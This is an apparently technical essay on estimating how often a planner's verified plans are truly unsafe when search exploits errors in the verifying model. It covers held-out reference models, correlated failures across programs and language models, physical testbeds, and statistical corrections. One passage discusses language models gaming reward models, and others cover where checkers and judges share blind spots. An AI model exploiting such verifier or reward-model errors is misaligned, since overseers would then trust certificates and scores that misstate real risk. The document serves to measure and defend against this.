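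To test this, Langevin and colleagues looked up the control scores of set-aside molecules whose optimized scores were similar to those the search reached. This gave the range of control scores to expect if the search added no disagreement of its own, and the search's control scores did not fall below it. Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks in which the three models agreed about the set-aside molecules, and the gap during the search largely disappeared. They had also started these searches from the set-aside molecules, which may have helped reduce the gap. They acknowledge that searches could still exploit biases, and some of the molecules were of poor quality even when their control scores were high.

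Some of the gap in the set-aside molecules is probably the winner's curse, since a model trained on other data will not repeat the first model's lucky errors. But a planner that favors plans because of such errors is still exploiting V, so comparing only plans with the same V score removes part of the effect a count is meant to detect.

To separate the two explanations, one could compare three groups of certified plans: plans chosen at random, unoptimized plans that score as well in V as the planner's, and the planner's own plans. Suppose that 10, 40 and 60 plans per 1,000 are unsafe in these groups. The rise from 10 to 40 comes from preferring plans that V rates highly, and the further rise to 60 comes from something else about the search, which may be reaching regions where V is unusually wrong. If the last two groups both had 40, Langevin and colleagues' explanation would fit, but the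 planner would still choose unsafe plans four times as often as random selection would. However, a strong planner's plans may score higher than every unoptimized plan, which would leave the second group empty.

These comparisons also need a reference that is correct about the plans. In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023) used a neural network as a simulated laboratory test and treated its output as the truth. Many of the molecules selected with the predictive models were false positives, even when those models had excellent accuracy metrics.

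*Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies* (Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami, 2023) divides the bias in a predicted score into two parts. The first arises because the model learned from a limited sample, which the search then reuses. A held-out model trained on a different sample can expose this part. The second, misspecification, arises because the model cannot represent the truth about the molecules that the search finds, and it would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. A held-out model of the same type would share this second part, so it cannot reveal it.

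In an experiment with 128 training molecules, the bias from misspecification was about twice the bias from sampling. A held-out model that differed only in its sample would then reveal about a third of the total bias. The sampling bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data, so with more data, most of the remaining bias is misspecification that both models share. Kajino and colleagues also show that splitting the data in half gives a poor estimate even of the sampling bias, because the second model has sampling errors of its own. They recommend the bootstrap, which repeats the whole optimization on resampled data. For the cart, engineers could fit V to half of the recorded stops and R to the other half. But if no cart braked on ice, neither model would have data on it.

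### Separate teams with the same mistakes

One possible remedy is to give the work to different people. Software engineers have tried this since the 1970s with N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and all 27 then ran on the same million random inputs.

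Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of those inputs. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults involved more than one program, and each common fault that Knight and Leveson had analyzed appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used.

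Knight and Leveson's data also show how much the choice of R can matter. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and version 20 failed on all of them. If version 8 were V and version 20 were R, R would catch none of V's failures. Version 22 was the least reliable version, with 9,656 failures, about ten times as many as version 20. But it failed on only 36 of the 323 inputs that version 8 got wrong, so as R it would catch the other 287, or 89%. It would also disagree with version 8 on 9,620 inputs that version 8 got right.

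Teams can make the same mistakes without communicating because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Suppose that 20% of hazards are hard, that each team independently misses half of those, and that nobody misses the rest. Each team then misses 10% of all hazards. Both teams miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of hazards, five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall, and R's sensitivity is 0.5.

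*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It combined 23 language models, from several companies, with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. Changing the programming language barely helped. Shape of Code reports between 424 and 426 such inputs within each language, so nearly all of them must be the same across languages.

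Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson did not think their specification was to blame, but every programmer in both experiments worked from the same document, so neither experiment could measure how much a second document would help. In Aguilar Martín's board game, a language model wrote 20 programs from a rulebook that left out the tiebreak, so using one of those programs to check another would never reveal the missing rule. The same could happen with the cart if both teams trust the same floor map or brake datasheet.

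A second program can still be useful when its errors are correlated with the first's. When Ron and colleagues combined programs in groups of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups had no failures.

### Models that share their training

Errors can also come from shared training data. A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers train language models to score well on it. To stop a language model from exploiting one reward model's errors, researchers have combined several into an ensemble. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested some ensembles whose members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) and others whose members differed only in the later fine-tuning. It analyzed several ways of gaming the reward that ensembles did not prevent. It also points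 out that varying only the fine-tuning captures uncertainty from having limited human preference data, but not uncertainty about what the models learned in pretraining. This resembles Kajino and colleagues' distinction between sampling error and misspecification.

Developers have an incentive to share more of the network between models because doing so saves computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that use one network with several final layers for this reason. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate adjustments inside the network resisted exploitation better than those that varied only the final layer.

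Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked their wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this trend continues, independent references will become harder to find among the best models. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

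Recent studies report correlations that one can compare with the table of miss rates:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate.
- *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, found 0.53 between model families and 0.67 within them.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found between 0.37 and 0.60 for numerical estimates from different models, and between 0.73 and 0.91 for repeated estimates from the same model.
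- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found 0.77 for forecasts by models from three companies. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

If misses by V and R were correlated at 0.39, R's sensitivity in the earlier example would be 0.55, and at a correlation of 0.77 it would be 0.21. These figures are only illustrations, because the studies measured errors in answers and estimates rather than missed hazards. Still, asking one company's model to write V and another's to write R is probably not enough.

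Adding more models of the same kind does not help much either. Kohli estimates that k models are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is their average correlation. The nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent models would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Several references that all pass a plan may therefore provide little more assurance than one.

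### Choosing a reference and measuring its dependence

Whoever commissions R should begin by listing what V relies on: its measurements, equations, source documents and known omissions. R should differ from V in as many of these as possible. For the cart, the two models might look like this:

| | V | R |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The manufacturer's brake tests | Stops recorded in the warehouse over a full year |
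| Modeling method | Equations of motion | A statistical model fitted to recorded stops |
| Team | The cart's supplier | The warehouse's safety staff |
| Omitted variables | Ice, tire temperature | Brake delay, exact load |

None of these differences is enough alone. Knight and Leveson's teams worked separately and still made the same mistakes, and a new method cannot reveal a hazard missing from its data. Differences in omitted variables probably matter most, because a model cannot predict failures caused by variables it omits.

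Keeping the teams apart prevents copying, but it leaves the differences between their models to chance. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them. A coordinator who has seen V could do the same, for example by requiring R's team to include temperature, without showing them V. The coordinator should also keep R's verdicts from the planner and from V's engineers, since each use makes R less independent.

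The next step is to measure the dependence that remains, which requires plans whose true status is known from accident records, planted hazards or physical runs. Suppose there are 400 unsafe plans, of which V misses 40, R misses 40, and both miss 10. If the misses were independent, we would expect both to miss the same 4 plans. R catches 30 of the 40 plans that V misses, so its sensitivity on those plans is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. The correlation between the misses is about 0.17.

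Reporting all four cells of this table (missed by both, by V only, by R only and by neither) lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often both models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. Here that is 10 out of 70 cases, or 14%, compared with about 5% if the errors were independent. Unlike overall agreement, this measure doesn't rise when the test includes more easy cases that both models get right. The experimenter should also run known safe plans to measure R's specificity.

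As with a simulator, the known unsafe plans should include some from the strongest planner available. Even then, the measured dependence will be too low if both teams left out a danger that appears in no accident record and nobody thought to plant. Finding such an omission requires physically running plans that pass verification against both models.

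## Using physical testbeds as the reference

A controller can do well in two simulators and still crash on real hardware. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to fly a drone. They tested each controller in a simulator on randomly drawn scenarios until they had 99% confidence that it would fail in at most 1% of them. One of the controllers that passed was a neural network combined with a conventional controller. It also flew better than a neural network alone in a second, more detailed simulator that used the manufacturer's model of the drone. On the real drone, the neural network alone completed the course, but the combined controller crashed at both update rates they tried. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the conventional part, which relied on an approximate model of the drone.

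If we treat the first simulator as V and the second as R, then V and R both missed an unsafe controller that only a flight revealed. A physical run doesn't rely on a set of equations to show whether a plan violated the specification, but it shows this only for one place and one occasion. Cao and colleagues flew in a 4 by 4 by 2.5 meter indoor cage, so even a perfect record there would provide little evidence about flying in wind.

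### How a testbed differs from the deployment world

Shell and O'Kane (2019), in *Reality as a simulation of reality*, treat a physical demonstration as one system imitating another. In one of their examples, a robot appears to cross an endless field of obstacles while standing still in a small arena. Other robots drive to wherever its sensors should detect an obstacle, and the imitation can run slower than real time. This setup would fairly test which way the robot decides to turn, but not whether it can stop.

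The same question applies to any testbed: which features of W does it reproduce, and does the specification depend on the others? For the warehouse cart, the differences might look like this:

| | Testbed | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Quarter-size cart | Full-size cart |
| Surfaces | Clean, level concrete | Ice, spilled oil, ramps |
| Sensors | Overhead cameras that track the cart | Dusty sensors on the cart itself |
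| Other agents | A foam dummy on a fixed track | Workers and forklifts that react to the cart |
| Duration | One-minute runs with cool brakes | Ten-hour shifts |
| Dangerous plans | Left out or slowed down | Carried out if certified |

Scaling down a test can change its result in ways that are easy to miss. *ROVER* (2025) describes a test of a small wheeled robot in which the experimenters shrank the scenario to 25% of its simulated size and halved the robot's speed. The robot reached its goal but turned more often than in simulation. Shrinking the warehouse test the same way would keep the cart's braking distance in proportion, because a cart at half the speed needs a quarter of the distance. But the delay before the brakes respond would not shrink. If the delay is 0.15 seconds, the full-size cart, moving at 4 m/s, travels 0.6 meters before it starts braking and stops after 2.6 meters, within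 the 3 meters available. The small cart, moving at 2 m/s, travels 0.3 meters before braking and needs another 0.5 meters to stop, so it hits an obstacle 0.75 meters away, a failure that would not happen in the warehouse.

Leaving out dangerous plans causes the opposite error, because it removes the plans most likely to be unsafe and so lowers the count. Slowing a plan down changes it, and the slower version may be safe when the original is not. On the icy floor, for example, the cart crashes at 4 m/s but stops in time at 2 m/s. It is better to run the plan at full speed into something soft, or to measure the stopping distance with no obstacle in place.

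### A racing car in two versions of a hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tested verified controllers on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drives down a hallway and makes a 90-degree right turn. It senses the walls with LiDAR, which measures distance along many laser rays, and a neural network converts those distances into steering commands. V consisted of a bicycle model of the car and a LiDAR model in which every ray returns the correct distance to the wall it hits.

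Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks in this model, then used a tool called Verisig to check whether the car would stay at least 0.3 meters from the walls for 7 seconds after starting anywhere in a 20-centimeter-wide strip in the middle of the hallway. To limit approximation errors, Verisig divided the strip into narrow pieces and checked each separately. Of twelve controllers that used 21 rays, it verified seven, ran out of time on four, and crashed on one.

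They then ran all twelve controllers in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. The hallway had reflective surfaces, which can deflect a ray so that the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. V contained no such faults. They ran each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
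|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 109 of 120 (91%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |
| The 7 that Verisig verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| The 5 that it did not | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

According to V, the seven verified controllers should never have hit a wall. They hit one in 6 of 70 runs with the hallway's surfaces covered and in 23 of 70 with them uncovered. Ivanov and colleagues attribute even the crashes in the covered hallway to LiDAR faults, which they could not completely eliminate.

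Covering the surfaces made the testbed more like V. This was a sensible way to check whether the rest of V was accurate, but the resulting estimate would have been too low for an ordinary hallway by a factor of almost four. The same could easily happen by accident, because people who build testbeds tend to remove whatever disrupts their experiments, such as glare, clutter and wet floors, and people who build models tend to leave out the same things. A testbed can therefore share errors with V, just as a second model can.

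The result here also depends on the unit of counting. If a controller counts as unsafe when it hits a wall at least once in ten runs, then five of the seven verified controllers were unsafe in the covered hallway and all seven were in the uncovered one. Both figures may still be too low for the property that Verisig proved, because the physical test recorded only whether the car hit a wall. A run that passed 10 centimeters from a wall counted as safe although it broke the 0.3-meter rule.

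Two of the seven verified controllers caused 18 of the 23 crashes in the uncovered hallway, while the other five crashed in 5 of their 50 runs. Two controllers that Verisig failed to verify were safe in 8 of 10 runs each, so certification was a poor guide to which controllers would cope with the faults. The difficulty of the proof may have been a better guide, since Verisig needed pieces 0.2 centimeters wide for the two worst verified controllers and 0.5 centimeters wide for the other five. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that needing smaller pieces is a sign of sensitivity to disturbed inputs, though seven controllers are too few to be sure.

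*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) compares three drone controllers in a flight cage, both in still air and in wind from a powerful fan. One controller had a mathematical proof of safety that assumed a simplified linear model of the drone. It was slower than the others in still air and failed in the wind. The other two, neural controllers that had passed statistical tests in simulation, coped with the wind. Whether the first controller counts as unsafe depends on whether W has gusts like the fan's, which a test in still air cannot show.

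### Adding the sensor faults to the model

When a physical test exposes something missing from V, engineers can try to add it. Ivanov and colleagues simulated the car with five rays missing near the turn. Four controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of these simulations, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 of 10 real runs in the uncovered hallway. The faults were therefore fairly easy to imitate once the crashes had revealed them, but the team did not manage to train a controller that could handle them.

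In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) studied how well a result from one model carries over to another. They simulated the car with two models of the faulty LiDAR, one that dropped rays and one that generated the readings with a neural network. They proved that the risk in the second model is at most the risk in the first plus a term for how far the car's trajectories differ between the two. For the controller with the lowest bound, the risk in the first model was 0.03 and the trajectory term was 0.78, on a scale where values above zero indicate a risk of hitting a wall. The bounds correctly identified the two best controllers, but most of each bound came from the difference between the models.

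Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, used 115 of Ivanov and colleagues' recorded drives to learn which rays fail at which positions. They compared their model with the real runs for four controllers:

| Controller | Safe real runs | Safe simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 2 | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
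| 4 | 0% | 29% |

The model ranks the worst controller last, but it overestimates the safety of all four. With about ten real runs per controller, the first three overestimates could easily be chance. The fourth is harder to attribute to chance, because a controller that is safe in 29% of runs would have only about a 3% chance of crashing in all ten. Waite and colleagues also had too few recordings to set any aside for testing, so they trained the model on all of them.

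They then added a second network that cleans up the LiDAR readings before the controller receives them, and verified the combination against the new model. The verification required 8,236 proofs, averaging about three hours each. They left testing the combination on a real car to future work, so there is still no physical count of how often the new certificate fails.

### The same tests in a simulator and on a track

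In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared a detailed simulator with reality. This is closer to what someone using a simulator as R needs than Ivanov and colleagues' comparison of a proof with reality. They tested a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, on a test track and in a simulator containing a 3D copy of the track. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and then continues. In both settings, a run violates the specification if the centers of the car and the pedestrian come within 2.5 meters of each other. On the track, the pedestrian was a dummy on a motorized platform.

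They simulated 1,294 cases, varying when the pedestrian starts, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. About 2% violated the rule. They then chose seven cases and ran each several times on the track, for 23 runs in total.

| Result in the simulator | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
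| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Safe by a clear margin | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All safe cases | 5 | 15 | 1 (6.7%) | 14 (93.3%) |

These are percentages of runs, not of cases. Both cases that were unsafe in the simulator produced some safe and some unsafe runs on the track. In one of the safe cases, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 meters over five runs. Part of this variation arose because the platform could not start automatically, and someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

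The results suggest that the simulator is useful for finding dangerous cases, but they do not give a failure rate for the car. Six of the 23 track runs (26%) were unsafe, but 35% of the track runs used cases that were unsafe in the simulator, compared with only about 2% of the simulated cases. Fremont and colleagues also drew the simulated cases uniformly from ranges they had chosen, so the sample does not measure how often real pedestrians hesitate in front of a turning car. They also left out a second group of unsafe cases, in which pedestrians started late, because those were harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

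The selection also distorts the simulator's apparent sensitivity. The simulator flagged the cases behind five of the six unsafe runs, for an apparent sensitivity of 83%. But about 1,268 of the 1,294 cases were safe in the simulator. If one in 15 of those would be unsafe on the track, as in the sample, the simulator would miss about 85 unsafe cases and catch only about 16, for a sensitivity of 16%. The true figure is probably higher, because the selected safe cases were closer to danger than most. The one-in-15 rate is also very weak evidence, because it rests on a single unsafe run. The 23 runs are therefore compatible with the simulator being either a good reference or a poor one.

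### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a plan goes through n physical runs without a failure. If the runs are independent and the plan's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

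Most physical tests are much smaller. Two of the racing car's verified controllers were safe in all ten runs in the covered hallway, which only shows that each fails less than 26% of the time there. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) put a small, verified safety module on a wheeled robot, with a shield that replaces unsafe actions in situations the proof does not cover. With the shield, there were no safety violations in any of their three simulated domains. But for the physical robot, even 20 runs without a collision would only show that it collides less than about 14% of the time. The proof also covers only which action the module chooses for a given LiDAR reading, so if a reflective surface hid a wall from the sensor, the robot could hit the wall even though the proof held.

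Larger tests quickly come to require a lot of time and staff. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up their scenario, and each run then took 10 to 15 minutes. At that pace, 300 runs would take 50 to 75 hours. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, which is why Corsi and colleagues call testing at that level infeasible.

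The formula also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the conditions of interest. For a hazard that changes from day to day, the number of days therefore matters more than the number of runs. The floor in the earlier example ices over on 3 mornings in 100. If an experimenter does all 300 runs on one morning, the chance that none of them takes place on ice is 97%. If the runs are spread over ten mornings, the chance is still 74%. With one run on each of 300 mornings, it is about 1 in 10,000.

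Running 300 randomly chosen certified plans once each bounds the average failure rate across all of the planner's certified plans. This is usually more useful for a count than running one plan 300 times, which bounds only that plan's failure rate. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Clean records are also weak evidence that search is harmless. Suppose that 0.1% of a weak planner's runs fail and 0.5% of a strong planner's do. The strong planner fails five times as often, but there is a 16% chance that 300 runs of each will produce no failures. To detect exploitation with a few hundred runs, an experimenter needs either a more common event to measure or a better way to choose which plans to test.

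### Running the plans on which V and R disagree

If a simulator or a held-out model serves as R, it can help choose which plans to run physically. Suppose V certifies 1,000 plans and R rates 50 of them unsafe. On the testbed, 30 of those 50 would fail, as would 19 of the other 950. Running the 50 plans on which V and R disagree would find 30 failures, compared with an average of two or three from running 50 plans chosen at random from the 1,000.

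This is a good way to find errors in V, and the track results follow the same pattern: 5 of 8 runs failed for flagged cases, compared with 1 of 15 for the rest. But the failure rate among the 50 chosen plans is 60%, while the true rate for all 1,000 is 4.9%. These runs also leave out the 19 unsafe plans that both V and R pass, so R's sensitivity would appear to be 100% when it is 30 out of 49, or 61%.

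The bias can also differ between planners. If R catches fewer of a strong planner's unsafe plans, V and R will disagree on fewer plans, leaving fewer to run physically. The experimenter should therefore reserve some physical runs for plans chosen at random from those that V and R both pass, and record each plan's probability of selection. The experimenter can then use those probabilities to combine physical runs and simulator verdicts into an unbiased estimate.

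### Checking the trajectory as well as the outcome

Each physical run can also show whether the machine moved in a way that V allows. Suppose V allows the cart any deceleration from 3.9 to 4.1 m/s², so from 4 m/s it should stop after 1.95 to 2.05 meters. If it stops after 2.6 meters on the testbed, the run is safe because the obstacle is 3 meters away, but V is wrong about the brakes. The real deceleration was only about 3.1 m/s². At that rate, the cart would need about 3.7 meters to stop from 4.8 m/s, a speed that V certifies. Assuming the brakes work equally well at the higher speed, the safe run shows that the 4.8 m/s plan is unsafe without anyone having to carry it out.

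This test checks reachset conformance, which requires every measurement to lie in the model's reachable set at that moment. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) applies it to physical machines. If the verifier is sound and has proved that nothing in this set violates the specification, a certified plan can cause a violation only if the machine leaves the set. Departures from the set are therefore at least as common as violations, and often much more common. If 1% of runs end in a violation and 20% in a departure, an experimenter would expect 3 violations and 60 departures in 300 runs. The 60 departures make it much easier to tell whether V fits a strong planner's plans worse than a weak planner's.

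*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* distinguishes two tests of whether a model matches measurements. The first checks each moment separately, while the second is stricter and requires a single run of the model to match the measurements at every moment. Suppose the cart's deceleration in V is constant during a stop, at some value from 3 to 4 m/s². A real cart starts braking at 4 m/s², but after half a second its brakes fade to 3. Its position is always within the range possible in V, so it passes the first test. It fails the second because no constant deceleration produces the same stop. The first test is enough for a rule about where the cart may be at each moment, but the second can reveal fading brakes before they cause a violation.

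Measurement errors can look like departures. If the cart's speed sensor reads 4 m/s when the true speed is 4.1, and the cart brakes at exactly 4 m/s², it will stop after 2.10 meters, just outside the allowed range. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) deals with checking runs against a model when sensors observe only part of the machine's state. If V predicts a single trajectory, every real run will differ from it slightly, so the experimenter has to set a tolerance before looking at the results.

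In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, the simulated and real verdicts mostly matched, but the car's trajectories differed. They simulated four of the track runs again, one of which had been unsafe, using the pedestrian timings recorded on the track. At the worst point, the real and simulated trajectories differed by about 5 to 11 on a scale that combines meters and seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by only about 1 to 4. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car, a problem they would have missed by comparing only the verdicts.

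However, the number of departures isn't the number of unsafe plans. A cart that stops after 1.8 meters has left the set that V allows, but it is safer than V predicted. A cart that drifts a few centimeters sideways in an empty aisle has also left the set, without breaking any rule. Engineers can respond to a departure by widening V until it contains the new measurements, and the verifier may then reject some plans that it used to certify. The runs that prompted the change will fit the new V automatically, so testing the new V requires new runs.

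Departures from the model may also become more common with harder search, even if violations of the specification do not. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) compared simulated driving with a verified model that allowed some deviation from the ideal path. More aggressive controllers broke the model's assumptions more often. If a strong planner's fast plans also break them more often on a testbed, this shows that its certificates rest on a less accurate model. The experimenter still has to check each plan against the specification to learn how many are unsafe.

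## Correcting many cheap verdicts with a few physical tests

Statisticians have several ways to combine thousands of verdicts from a simulator or a held-out model with a few physical runs. The experimenter judges every certified plan with R, then runs a random sample of them on the testbed. Comparing the two verdicts on each sampled plan shows how often R errs in each direction, and the experimenter can use these comparisons to correct R's count for all the plans.

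The corrected count estimates how many plans would fail on the testbed, not in the warehouse. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below assume that each plan either always fails or never fails.

### Testing plans that R passed

Physically testing only the plans that R flags as unsafe would never reveal the unsafe plans that R missed. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans from each planner, R missed 4 of the weak planner's unsafe plans and 42 of the strong planner's.

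Medical researchers face the same temptation to check only the positive results. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually give a confirmatory test only to people who have already tested positive, although estimating sensitivity and specificity usually requires independently confirming who has the disease and who does not.

The experimenter can still test flagged plans at a higher rate, as long as the passed plans have a known chance of selection. Suppose they run all 27 of the strong planner's flagged plans and a random 100 of the 973 that R passed, and find 18 unsafe plans in the first group and 4 in the second. The estimated total is 18 + 973 × 4/100, or about 57. Its standard error is about 19 plans, barely below the 20 from testing 127 plans chosen at random, because R is poor at detecting this planner's unsafe plans. If R had a sensitivity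 of 0.8, the same number of runs would give a standard error of about 12.

### Correcting for known error rates

Let q be the share of certified plans that R judges unsafe, and p the share that really are. Dividing the formula for the expected count by the number of plans gives

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain p turns this into

q = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

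The term 1 − specificity is the share that R would flag if every plan were safe. Subtracting it and dividing by the factor that multiplies p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Correcting for a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969 lowers the estimate to 2.4%.

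Applied to the two planners, the formula gives a correct answer only if the error rates belong to the planner in question.

| | Weak planner | Strong planner |
|---|---|---|
| Share that R flags (q) | 0.0258 | 0.0274 |
| Estimated unsafe plans, using a sensitivity of 0.8 for both | 20 | 22 |
| Estimated unsafe plans, using each planner's own sensitivity (0.8 and 0.3) | 20 | 60 |

For the strong planner, the wrong sensitivity gives (0.0274 − 0.01)/0.79 = 0.022, and the right one gives 0.0174/0.29 = 0.06. An experimenter who measured R's sensitivity once, on the weak planner, would report 20 unsafe plans for the weak planner and 22 for the strong one, and conclude that harder search does no harm. The correction makes this mistake look more trustworthy, because the experimenter can now claim to have accounted for R's errors. The experimenter therefore has to measure the error rates again at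 each level of optimization pressure.

Researchers who use one AI model to grade others' answers have faced the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects such grades with a method based on the Rogan–Gladen formula. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that error rates carry over to new material if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. In the warehouse, R's verdict also depends on why a plan is unsafe, because R includes ice but not oil.

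Fiedler measured sensitivity + specificity − 1 for Mistral Large as a judge of biology answers, and found 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Correcting both models' grades with the same error rates could lead to a confident conclusion there that the better model was worse. In simulations where this quantity was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave worse comparisons than the uncorrected grades.

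### How precise the correction is

Even with the right error rates, the estimate can be very uncertain. In the HIV example, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate of 2.4%. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 uninfected people.

Specificity matters so much because most of the people or plans being tested are negative. Suppose the experimenter measures R's specificity on 100 safe plans and its sensitivity on 30 unsafe ones, all from the strong planner. The estimate of 60 unsafe plans then has a standard error of about 41. Uncertainty in the specificity would by itself give a standard error of about 32. Finding the 30 unsafe plans would also take about 500 physical runs of randomly chosen plans, since only 6% of the planner's plans are unsafe.

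The formula can even give a negative number. With a specificity of 0.97 and a sensitivity of 0.3, the strong planner would have about −10 unsafe plans. Edwards and colleagues explain that such results mean the error rates are incompatible with the observed share. R flagged only 27 of the 1,000 plans, but it would be expected to flag 30 if every plan were safe, and more if any were unsafe. The difference may be due to chance in a small sample, or the specificity may have been measured on plans unlike these.

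### Using the paired differences directly

The experimenter does not have to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Score a plan 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The estimate of p is

average of R's verdicts on all the plans + average of (physical verdict − R's verdict) on the paired plans.

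Suppose R flags 27 of the strong planner's 1,000 plans, so its verdicts average 0.027. The experimenter physically runs 100 of the plans, chosen at random, and finds six unsafe ones. R flagged two of these and missed four, and it also flagged one safe plan. The physical result minus R's verdict is +1 for each of the four missed plans, −1 for the false alarm and 0 for the other 95, so the difference averages 0.03. The estimate is 0.027 + 0.03 = 0.057, or 57 unsafe plans out of 1,000.

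This works however bad R is, because the average difference in a random sample estimates R's average error on all the plans. But the sample has to come from the same planner as the plans being counted. For the weak planner, the difference averages −0.0058, because R's false alarms outnumber the unsafe plans it misses. Adding that to the strong planner's 0.0274 gives 22 unsafe plans, the same wrong answer as before.

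If there are n paired plans and R judges N other plans from the same planner, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of the differences)/n + (variance of R's verdicts)/N.

R can judge so many plans that the term with N becomes negligible. The remaining term depends on the variance of the differences, whereas with physical runs alone it would depend on the variance of the physical verdicts. R therefore helps only if the differences vary less than the physical verdicts.

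When R is poor, the original method can be less precise than ignoring R. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying R's contribution by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves R out. With the best weight, 100 paired runs give the same precision as 100/(1 − ρ²) physical runs without R, where ρ is the correlation between R's verdicts and the physical ones. The table assumes that R has a specificity of 0.99 and judges a very large number of plans.

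| Plans that are unsafe | R's sensitivity | Correlation (ρ) | What 100 paired runs are worth, original method | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.8 | 0.81 | 264 runs | 286 runs |
| 6% | 0.3 | 0.42 | 112 runs | 122 runs |
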